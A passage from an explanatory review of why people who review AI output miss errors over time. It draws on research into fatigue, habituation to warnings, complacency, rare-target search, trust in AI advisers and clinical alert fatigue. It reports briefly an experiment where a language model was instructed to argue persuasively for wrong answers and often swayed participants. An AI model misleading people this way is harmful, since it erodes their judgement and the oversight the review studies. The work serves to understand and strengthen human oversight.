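The main comparison used the afternoon overlap between shifts, when nurses who had started in the morning worked alongside others who had just arrived. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for the afternoon nurses. Both groups took calls from the same pool in effectively random order, so neither the time of day nor the mix of patients could explain a difference between them. The second comparison was between calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, where the nurse had taken at least five calls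 in quick succession both before and after the break.

| Outcome and comparison | Calls | Estimated effect of more fatigue | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rating, late or early in shift | 6,158 | Odds × 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| Urgency, late or early in shift | 9,648 | +0.05 standard deviations | −0.002 to 0.102 | 22 |
| Usual rating, before or after break | 2,779 | Odds × 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
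| Urgency, before or after break | 3,794 | −0.04 standard deviations | −0.103 to 0.020 | 48 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, each result was more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. Both estimates from before and after breaks were in the opposite direction to the predicted effect.

The Bayes factors make the null result look somewhat stronger than it is. They depend on how large an effect the researchers considered possible beforehand, and Andersson and colleagues allowed for very large ones, using a prior with a standard deviation of 10 on an urgency scale that runs from 0 to 4. With a prior that wide, data showing a small effect tend to favor the null. If they had expected differences of around 0.2 points, the urgency result for the overlapping shifts would have been close to neutral. The intervals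 are a better guide. They suggest that being late in a shift raised urgency by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the chance of a usual rating from, say, 50% to at most 55%. The study therefore rules out an effect nearly as large as the steep drop in the parole data, but not a slight one.

It also shows that a pattern across the day can look like decision fatigue when fatigue explains little of it. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. But when Andersson and colleagues compared tired and fresh nurses at the same hour, they found hardly any difference. Different people call at night, when many other clinics are closed. Similarly, if a company's agents do different work at different hours, a rise in approvals in the late afternoon may not mean that its reviewers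 are tired.

### Would AI reviewers hold up as well as the nurses?

The result is most relevant to people who review AI output much as the nurses handled calls, spending several minutes on each of about 20 or 25 substantial cases a day. It gives some reason to doubt that an experienced developer will start approving pull requests by default in the afternoon merely because of the decisions made that morning. It also makes decision fatigue a less likely explanation for the low catch rate of Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, unless approving commands is far more tiring than judging whether a caller's chest pain is an emergency.

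People reviewing AI output might do worse than the nurses for several reasons. The nurses averaged almost five minutes between calls, although they spent part of that time writing up the case. They also had a lunch break, one or two shorter breaks, and software that guided them through a caller's symptoms. A caller who is in pain and expects an answer is also hard to ignore. A user answering hundreds of permission prompts has none of this support. Every call also required the nurses to choose a rating, so they had no equivalent of the "approve" button.

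The study also measured urgency ratings, not mistakes. If tired nurses had overrated some calls and underrated about as many others, average urgency would have stayed the same while their judgement got worse. Tired nurses might also have drifted away from their usual ratings, which would have counted as evidence against decision fatigue. In the terms used for reviewers, the null result is much more informative about a shift in criterion than about sensitivity.

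Finally, Andersson and colleagues inferred fatigue from hours and calls rather than asking the nurses how tired they were. A comparison within one day also doesn't show what happens over months, because a nurse who had become careless after years on the phones would be equally careless at the start and end of a shift.

### Tuning out a familiar warning

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, could explain a decline even in people who aren't tired. A person who no longer notices a clock ticking will still notice a knock at the door. The response also recovers, at least partly, after a break from the stimulus.

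Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, use a theory from 1970 to explain why people pay less attention to repeated warnings. In this theory, the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it, then compares each new warning with that model. If they match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the screen. If they don't match, the person pays attention again, a process called sensitization. The model weakens when the person hasn't seen the warning for a while, so an old warning can seem fairly new.

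The first stage happens quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply on the second exposure and kept falling after that. It fell much less for "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time.

Vance and colleagues (2018) then ran a longer experiment, which lasted a five-day working week and combined brain scans with eye tracking. They looked for two signs of habituation, a weaker brain response to repeated images and fewer pauses of the eyes on a familiar warning. Attention fell over the week, despite recovering partly overnight. People habituated substantially less to polymorphic warnings, which could include a symbol, have a red background, jiggle or zoom into view. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings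 Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) also reports that polymorphic warnings kept their advantage for all five days. The two papers share a basic design and most of their authors, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The second experiment in the 2018 paper measured behaviour, because brain scans and eye movements can't show whether anyone made worse decisions. Someone who has read a warning ten times needs less time to recognise it, and a smaller brain response may only mean that the brain has become more efficient. For three weeks, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the private data each app wanted. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less. Those who saw polymorphic warnings also became less careful, but at a substantially lower rate, and still heeded most of them after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying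 Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit of polymorphic warnings at 20%.

The comparison between the two groups is the best evidence here that habituation affects decisions. People in both groups could learn that most apps are harmless, and both could grow impatient with the warnings. These other causes might explain why compliance fell in both groups, but they can't easily explain why it fell more slowly in one, because a red background or a jiggle gives no new information about whether an app is safe. A jiggling red box may also be more alarming than a plain one, but that would more likely raise compliance from the first day than slow its decline.

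Heeding warnings more often also doesn't show that people are better at telling intrusive apps from harmless ones. If polymorphic warnings made people refuse more apps of both kinds, they would have lowered the criterion for refusing without improving sensitivity. That may be worthwhile when a missed danger would do serious harm, but it interrupts more legitimate work.

### When the words change but the box does not

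Anthropic's testers missed a change in the text of a prompt whose form stayed the same. Older experiments summarised by Vance and colleagues suggest that such changes are easy to miss. In one, people dismissed the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% noticed at once. In another, showing a box more often cut the share who noticed a change to a third. These experiments ran online in a single session, with far more warnings than most people saw at the time. Vance and colleagues criticised that as unrealistic in 2018, but it fairly describes using a coding agent with the prompts switched on.

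People may even be habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether habituation to routine notifications carries over to security warnings that look like them. Online, 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". Half the participants saw a security warning instead after the first picture, before any score boxes, and the other half saw it after the fifteenth. Most thought the warning was real.

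People who had already dismissed 14 score boxes paid less attention to the warning, as measured by their mouse movements and response times, and were less likely to heed it. The effect was stronger the more the warning resembled the score box. Software companies encourage developers to make their dialogs look consistent, so habituation to one dialog is likely to carry over to others often. A developer who switches coding agents may already be habituated to the new agent's prompts if they resemble the old one's.

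Vance and colleagues also checked whether participants were simply tired of clicking. They showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck where the others saw a security warning. A tired person should respond sluggishly to anything, but someone habituated to dialog boxes should respond to the duck as a fresh participant would. They concluded from this comparison that the carry-over came from habituation, not fatigue.

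The duck is a clever control, but the task took only about five minutes, and nobody is exhausted after clicking "continue" 14 times. The result shows that habituation can develop without fatigue. Fatigue may still play a part after 300 prompts, but nobody has used the duck control in a test that long.

This research is also difficult to apply to AI output because security warnings repeat much the same text each time, while two pull requests rarely contain the same code. Habituation in the strict sense therefore better explains why people ignore permission prompts than why they read code less carefully. Code reviewers could still habituate to the general look of agents' pull requests.

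### How to tell a tired reviewer from a habituated one

The timing of a decline can help distinguish fatigue from habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* followed code reviewers over weeks or months. Ordinary fatigue can't build up steadily over that long because reviewers sleep each night, so it poorly explains the rise in approvals, although months of overwork might have a similar effect. Habituation can build up over days because a night without the stimulus only partly restores attention. Either could explain a decline within a single afternoon.

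The usual test for fatigue is to let the reviewer rest and see whether the catch rate recovers. This doesn't settle the matter, because a rest from work is also a rest from the prompts, and the habituated reviewer would recover somewhat too. It is more informative to change one thing at a time:

| After a long session of prompts | If the reviewer is tired | If the reviewer is habituated |
|---|---|---|
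| An hour of rest, then the same prompts | Catch rate recovers | Catch rate recovers partly |
| An hour of other demanding work, then the same prompts | Stays low or falls further | Recovers partly |
| No break, but all prompts now look different | Stays low | Recovers |
| No break, then an unrelated task | Poor performance | Normal performance |

These are predictions from the definitions of fatigue and habituation, and real reviewers may experience both. The new look has to apply to harmless and dangerous prompts alike, since turning only the dangerous ones red would show reviewers which ones to reject. The tester also has to count false rejections, in case the new look makes reviewers suspicious of every prompt.

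Telephone calls revived Mackworth's watchers, and any surprise, including a sudden change in the prompts, may wake a tired person for a few minutes. To control for this, a tester could interrupt every reviewer in the same way, perhaps with a short phone call, and then change the prompts for only half of them. If only that half recovers, and still does well an hour later, habituation is a more likely cause than fatigue.

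## When is it reasonable to check a reliable system less?

Fatigue and habituation are lapses of attention, but a rested, attentive reviewer may also check less on purpose, because the system has rarely been wrong and there is other work to do. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often the system errs, how much harm a missed error would do, and how much time and effort a check takes.

### When does checking stop paying?

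Suppose a check takes two minutes and always finds a fault, while a missed fault takes 50 minutes to repair. If a share p of outputs is faulty, accepting an output unread leads to an average of 50p minutes of repair. Checking saves time when 50p is more than 2, which means when p is above 4%.

The reviewer doesn't know p but can learn about it by checking outputs. Statisticians often describe beliefs about p with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Suppose the reviewer starts at Beta(1, 9), which puts the expected error rate at 10%. Each bad output they find adds one to a, and each clean one adds one to b. After n clean checks in a row, the expected error rate is 1/(10 + n).

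| Clean checks so far | Expected error rate | Expected cost of accepting the next output unread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 6.7% | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 | 5% | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 | 4% | 2 minutes |
| 16 | 3.8% | 1.9 minutes |

After 15 clean checks, the reviewer does equally well by checking or accepting. After 16, accepting is better, so the reviewer stops checking. If one of the checks had turned up an error, the reviewer would have needed 41 checks in all to reach the same point.

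The reviewer then accepts every output, so their catch rate drops from 100% to zero, even though they are neither tired nor bored. If the true error rate is 2%, this is the right decision, and it saves a minute per output.

### What the reviewer can no longer find out

A reviewer who stops checking also stops finding errors, so their estimate stays at 3.8% even if the system's error rate changes. That estimate may also have been wrong from the start. If a system gets 10% of its outputs wrong, about 19% of its reviewers would still see 16 good outputs in a row, stop checking, and never learn that their estimate was too low. Each would lose three minutes per output, or 50 hours over 1,000 outputs.

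The system may also change. Suppose errors become rarer but more serious, perhaps because people give a better model more important work. If 1% of outputs are bad and each bad one loses 500 minutes, accepting an output unread loses five minutes on average, and checking is worthwhile again. It would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.4%, and a reviewer who started from Beta(1, 9) would need 241 clean checks before their estimate fell below that. The reviewer who stopped after 16 has far too little evidence to justify stopping.

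Stopping after 16 checks is short-sighted even if nothing changes, because a check also provides information about future outputs. The 17th check takes only about five seconds more than it saves. If it finds an error, the expected error rate rises to 7.4%, and checking later outputs becomes worthwhile again. That possibility justifies the 17th check if at least two more outputs will follow. A reviewer who expects thousands more should keep checking for longer, but should still stop eventually.

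Random spot checks are a quick way to keep learning about a system's error rate. Checking one output in 20 takes an average of six seconds per output. On average, 19 bad outputs will get through before the reviewer catches one, however common they are. The reviewer must also be willing to discount old evidence. Suppose they have done 100 clean spot checks after the first 16 when the error rate suddenly rises to 10%. If they give every check equal weight, they will need to catch about seven errors before their estimate exceeds 4%. That would take around 1,400 outputs, and some 130 bad ones would get through. It would be better to give recent checks more weight, or to restart the estimate whenever the developer releases a new version.

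### Complacency or sensible neglect?

Aviation researchers have debated for decades when it is reasonable to check a reliable system less, because pilots supervise automation that rarely fails and sometimes don't notice when it does. Researchers call it complacency when an operator monitors automation less than they should.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant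 reliability were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures than those with alternating reliability.

Reasonable learning could explain part of this, since automation that repeatedly gets worse gives its operator new reasons to check. But some of the automation in the constant condition was consistently poor, and an operator who had only learned how good it was should have kept watching it closely.

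Participants also noticed failures very consistently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. A developer who answers an agent's prompts while writing other code faces this competition more than someone whose whole job is to review.

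In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. An operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time, and the best strategy is to decide how often to look at each based on how often it fails and how serious its failures are. A highly reliable instrument needs only an occasional look, so even an ideal operator will miss failures that happen between looks. To show complacency, researchers must work out how often the operator should have looked and find that they looked less often. In the earlier example, a reviewer who checks one output in 20 misses 95% of faults, but may still be checking as often as they should.

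Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies such a standard to data from an earlier flight-simulation experiment. In their model, the best monitoring strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, so they were falling short of that strategy. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

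Most evidence about AI review has the weakness that Moray and Inagaki identified, which is that it doesn't include an estimate of how much checking the output deserved. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which is surely too many if the commands are real. But when reviewers approve more AI-written code as they see more of it, we can't call them complacent without such an estimate.

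### Should a reviewer catch fewer faults when faults are rare?

Even a reviewer who looks at every output has to decide how much evidence of a fault is enough to reject it. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

c = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss) ]

where p is again the share of outputs that are bad. The rarer the faults, the higher the criterion should be, because a suspicious-looking output is more likely to be a false alarm. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5, as in the earlier examples, the formula gives these catch rates:

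| Share of outputs that are bad | Best catch rate if a miss costs the same as a false rejection | Best catch rate if a miss costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 97% |
| 5% | 53% | 90% |
| 1% | 28% | 73% |

A reviewer who correctly realises that the AI has improved should accept its outputs more readily, and so catch a smaller share of the remaining faults. Fewer bad outputs still get through in total. If accepting a bad output is as harmful as rejecting a good one, misses per 2,000 outputs fall from about 97 to 14 as the share of bad outputs falls from 20% to 1%. A falling catch rate can reflect a real drift toward acceptance and still be a sensible response to a better system. But when misses are very harmful, the catch rate should stay high even if faults are rare.

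People require stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It appears in laboratory searches for letters and lines, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it also affects trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards.

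A reviewer can miss a rare fault even though an AI's output stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Radiologists' images stay on the screen in the same way, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* estimates that only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. One reason for missing rare faults is that people stop looking sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and decide more quickly that nothing is there.

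*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which about half the trials had a target and one in which 30% or fewer did. The criterion, meaning how much evidence people needed before reporting a target, was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The criterion shifted more when the difference in how common targets were was larger. The shift was not reliably smaller for professional searchers than for novices.

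The average may be too large, because smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can be a sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the rest lacked the necessary data. The effect also doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

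In Anthropic's experiment, testers who got past 50 prompts had seen at most one dangerous command, or less than 2% of the commands. Some of their misses may have come from using a standard for approving commands that suited the harmless ones they had seen up to then.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce, even in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one, inserting short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback on people's answers, helped them find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

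### Does trust in an AI grow with experience?

In the Beta example, the reviewer starts out suspicious and comes to trust the system as good outputs accumulate. If people behave this way, growing trust could explain a rise in acceptance over weeks of use. But Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people often trust an AI from the start (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*).

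The researchers ran four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic, and got only about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" adviser always argued for the wrong one, and a "mixed" adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to the adviser's side.

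Participants in some groups learned the correct answer after each discussion, while others got no feedback.

| Participants who followed the AI on the fifth question | Helpful so far | Mixed so far | Unhelpful so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
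| Experiment 4, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The figures from the first two experiments are high partly because participants were very unsure of their answers to the questions used. In the third, 203 students discussed a question with the AI after answering it correctly with about 95% confidence. The AI always argued for the wrong answer, so following it meant accepting a bad output. With feedback, participants followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the two rates did not differ reliably.

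Reliance was high even before the AI had a track record. In the fourth experiment, when the AI disagreed with participants on the first question, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, reliance neither rose nor fell systematically over the five discussions. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "starts high and is lost rather than gained".

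If people already accept most of what an AI tells them on the first day, months of good experience can't raise their acceptance much, so slowly growing trust is unlikely to be the only cause of drift. Repeated use also had little effect unless participants found out who was right. So a reviewer who rarely learns what became of the outputs they accepted should show little growth in trust. If their acceptance keeps rising anyway, the cause is probably something else, such as habituation, workload or a real improvement in the AI.

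The same experiments also provide some evidence that people rely more on an AI once they can confirm its good record, if their reliance has room to rise. In the third, 67% of participants followed a helpful AI when feedback had confirmed that it was right, but only 38% did without that confirmation. Jones and colleagues did not test this comparison, but each group had at least 39 people, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In an exploratory comparison in the fourth, people with no experience of the AI followed it 74% of the time, and those who had seen it be right four times followed it 90% of the time. The evidence for this rise was weaker when the researchers used a different baseline.

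Five short chats in one session are also limited evidence about a reviewer who has seen thousands of outputs. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and they were asking for advice rather than looking for faults. A code reviewer starts with more scepticism than someone who asks a chatbot about a physics puzzle, and failed tests provide some of the feedback that participants in the second experiment lacked.

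### Knowing that the AI is unreliable

In the first experiment, participants who had seen the unhelpful AI be wrong four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still followed it on the fifth question. If trust is the belief that the next output is good, people can accept an output without much trust, perhaps because the argument is fluent or because they have no better idea of their own.

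Participants without feedback sometimes resisted false advice but didn't become more suspicious of the adviser. In the second experiment, the unhelpful AI persuaded people less often than the helpful one in the first four discussions, when people were confident of their own answers. On the fifth question, where they were unsure, they followed both AIs equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A reviewer might similarly reject one bad pull request and then approve the next as readily as before.

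### Why feedback can make reviewers more lenient

Feedback made people more careful with an unhelpful AI, but it has the opposite effect in searches for rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion for reporting a target rose about one standard deviation more with feedback after each trial than without it. This makes sense if feedback teaches people how common errors are. People who work with a bad AI learn that errors are common and become stricter, while people who search mostly empty images are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find and more readily accept that an image is empty.

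Without feedback, people can even become stricter as what they are looking for becomes rarer. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories one at a time. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline items they had previously left out. A reviewer who seldom sees a serious fault and never learns whether their decisions were right might likewise start rejecting outputs for trivial faults. In searches for road hazards and leukaemia cells, however, withholding feedback mostly just removed the shift towards leniency.

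Telling reviewers after every output that they were right to approve it may make them less likely to catch the next fault. Summary feedback at the end of a block of trials had no clear effect on the criterion (how much evidence reviewers need before they report a fault), but all the evidence on summaries came from one publication.

Feedback also has to show who made the mistake. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which people worked with automation that became more or less reliable over time, and received immediate feedback on their own performance. Trust fell in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. People may not have been able to tell from a score for the joint result whether they or the automation had erred. Feedback on real AI output has the same problem, since a bug report may arrive weeks after someone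 approved the code, and the fault may lie in a different change.

### Does reliance grow over weeks and months?

Longer studies generally find that people rely on AI more over time, but they say little about whether people catch fewer of its errors.

In the month-long experiment in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's agreement with an AI in conversation rose from 20.9% or 23.0% (the paper gives both figures) to 28.5% by week four. The share of their conversation that showed independent thinking stayed at about 7%. Questions to the AI rose from 12.8% to 17.7%, then fell to 15.6%. So people agreed more without clearly questioning the AI less. Some of the extra agreement may have been justified, since the AI could help them recognise misinformation.

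Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, while people's confidence that they could verify its answers declined. But each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, some people left and others joined between surveys, and there was no control group. Lower confidence also doesn't necessarily mean that people made less effort to verify answers.

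*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI over time, although they knew that it made mistakes. Such growth in trust could easily go unnoticed in five short chats. Transparency and consistency seemed to matter to the experts as well as performance, so they were not simply counting errors, as the reviewer in the Beta example does.

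People can also gain confidence in an AI from unchecked work that looks complete, whereas in the Beta example only a completed check can raise the reviewer's confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, and removed a key step from each of the AI's plans. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive the AI's advice or not. Those who received it became more confident in the AI and in themselves, although people who relied on the advice often failed to notice the missing step.

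Some users start checking an AI when it becomes blatantly wrong. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) gave people questions about videos over three rounds, with an AI that was helpful in the first round and deceptive in the second. The share who asked the AI and then checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. But most people didn't do this, and the share who asked the AI without watching the relevant part of the video grew over the three rounds.

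It is still unclear how much greater trust reduces checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that earlier work had not directly tested this in everyday chatbot use, and suggests that people may check out of routine, regardless of how much they trust the system. If so, a developer who always runs the tests before merging a change would keep catching the faults that tests reveal, even after coming to trust the agent.

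## Does overload always push people toward acceptance?

Doctors have had computer advice for much longer than developers have had coding agents, and overloaded doctors mostly reject it. Hospital software interrupts them with alerts about risky prescriptions and overdue care, such as a vaccination. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) summarises research showing that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts, meaning that they dismiss them without following the advice. People in medicine call this "alert fatigue". Unlike the approval fatigue of people who use AI agents, it leads people to reject advice rather than accept it.

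Overload doesn't always push people toward acceptance. A clinician who responds to it by dismissing every alert rejects the good ones along with the bad. The question is what determines whether overload leads people to accept more or reject more.

### More reminders, fewer accepted

Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

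The researchers looked for differences between clinicians who accepted many reminders and those who accepted few:

| Difference between clinicians | Relative change in reminders accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | −30% | −40% to −18% |
| Share of repeated reminders five points higher | −10% | −14% to −5% |
| 100 more visits per year | +1% | 0 to +2% |
| One more drug warning per visit | +91% | +39% to +164% |

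These changes are proportional, so a 30% drop would lower a 20% acceptance rate to 14%. A repeat is a reminder that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

Simple arithmetic could explain most of the 30% drop, even if clinicians don't give up when they get more reminders. Suppose every clinician has time to act on the same number of reminders per visit, however many appear. The median clinician got 3.2 per visit. With 4.2, the share accepted would fall by 24%, which is well within the study's interval, although the clinician would be acting on just as many as before. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes roughly this pattern after an alert was redesigned. The alert appeared 42,527 times a week instead of 12,872, but clinicians still clicked its link 0.67 times per patient. Clicks per alert fell from more than a half to about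 one in seven.

The effect of repeats may also be less worrying than it looks. After clinicians in the New York study overrode a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. A doctor who has already decided that a test is unnecessary has little reason to reconsider when the same reminder reappears. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because nobody could check more than a million alerts by hand, and they acknowledge that many overrides are appropriate.

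The amount of work, measured in visits per year, made no difference. This seems to count against overload as a cause, but a part-time doctor with few visits a year may still have very busy days, and the records contained nothing about time pressure or interruptions. The finding that more drug warnings went with more accepted reminders is harder to reconcile with overload, because warnings take up attention too. Ancker and colleagues suspect that patients on many drugs explain it.

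### Does a new alert wear out?

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians habituate to an alert, which they call desensitization. They followed six reminders that the network had introduced during the study. If clinicians habituated, acceptance should have started high and then declined. Acceptance followed that pattern for only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and many of those patients had probably gotten the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

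This is only weak evidence against habituation. The six reminders were new, but the clinicians were already seeing thousands of others a year in the same software. The experiment with score boxes and security warnings found that people can be habituated to a message they have never seen if it resembles familiar ones. If that happened here, acceptance would have been low from the first day and had little room to fall.

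Physicians did respond less over time to another kind of alert, which asked them to consider a patient for a clinical trial (Embi and Leonard, 2012, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*). According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, the 178 physicians' response rate started at about 50%, dropped by 2.7% every two weeks before levelling off, and was 35% in week 36. The physicians may have got used to the alerts, or learned that the alerts seldom suited their patients. Recruiting for someone else's research is also easier to put off than vaccinating a patient.

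Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, argue that physicians override alerts out of habit. They studied a single alert at a hospital campus in Singapore, which asked physicians whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The hospital introduced it in March 2017 with its own design, so nobody had seen it before. Over 20 months it appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 physicians, who dismissed it 91% of the time. Dismissing it took one click, while answering it properly meant giving a reason or ordering the catheter's removal. A dismissed alert came back whenever the physician reopened the patient's record.

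Physicians took 5.9 seconds on average to deal with their first alert and 2.4 seconds to deal with their 60th. They dismissed 13% of all alerts in under a second, which is too fast to have read them. Wang and colleagues also gave each physician a habit score H, which they updated after every alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast habits form. With an α of 0.05, a physician whose score starts at 0 reaches 0.64 after dismissing 20 alerts in a row. A score one standard deviation higher went with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on α.

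The score is a weighted average of past dismissals, so it can't distinguish habit from consistent judgement. A physician whose patient plainly needs the catheter may dismiss the alert 20 times for the same good reason. The drop in handling time is also ambiguous, since a familiar alert takes less time to recognise. The dismissals in under a second are better evidence of reflex, though a reflexive dismissal can still be correct.

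Acceptance did not decline in some newer data. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, and between 62% and 66% in the years between. But there were only 2,361 alerts in total, while the median clinician in New York got over 4,000 reminders a year. Clinicians also distinguished between cases, accepting 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before and 96% when the patient had not.

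Emergency staff accepted 72 of their 75 painkiller alerts, a higher share than any other specialty. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, which includes a sample of 46,212 medication alerts from Saudi Arabia, physicians also accepted a higher share of alerts in the emergency room (78%) than in outpatient clinics (71%). Emergency rooms are usually busy, so a busy workplace evidently doesn't have to make staff dismiss alerts reflexively.

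Researchers have mostly not settled how to recognise alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found an operational definition in only one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. The paper recommends measuring a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This requires judging which responses were appropriate, but only three of the 22 reviews reported how often clinicians overrode alerts inappropriately.

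### Loan officers before lunch

Credit officers also seem to refuse more requests at certain hours. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, analysed 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016 on businesses' requests for easier repayment terms. The bank's algorithm had already handled the straightforward requests, so each officer saw only the harder ones, about 46 per day. The officers approved 40% of these.

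A typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11:00. The chance was three to four percentage points lower between 11:00 and 14:00, returned to its earlier level between 15:00 and 17:00, and was almost four points lower after 17:00. An electronic queue assigned the cases, so officers couldn't save the long ones for later. The hour of the decision had little relation to whether the customer eventually repaid.

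Baer and Schnall attribute the dips to decision fatigue, which hardly showed up among the Swedish nurses. Baer and Schnall did not know when the officers took breaks, so they couldn't check whether approvals recovered because officers had rested. The first dip also began at 11:00, when some officers had been at work for only an hour or two.

They estimate that the bank lost $509,023 in a month because tired officers refused requests that they would have approved in the early morning. The estimate assumes that approving a request makes repayment more likely. Customers with approved requests did repay more often, even after adjustment for the risk factors in the bank's database. But the officers may have approved those requests because of something reassuring that the database didn't record, in which case approval itself would have done less to improve repayment.

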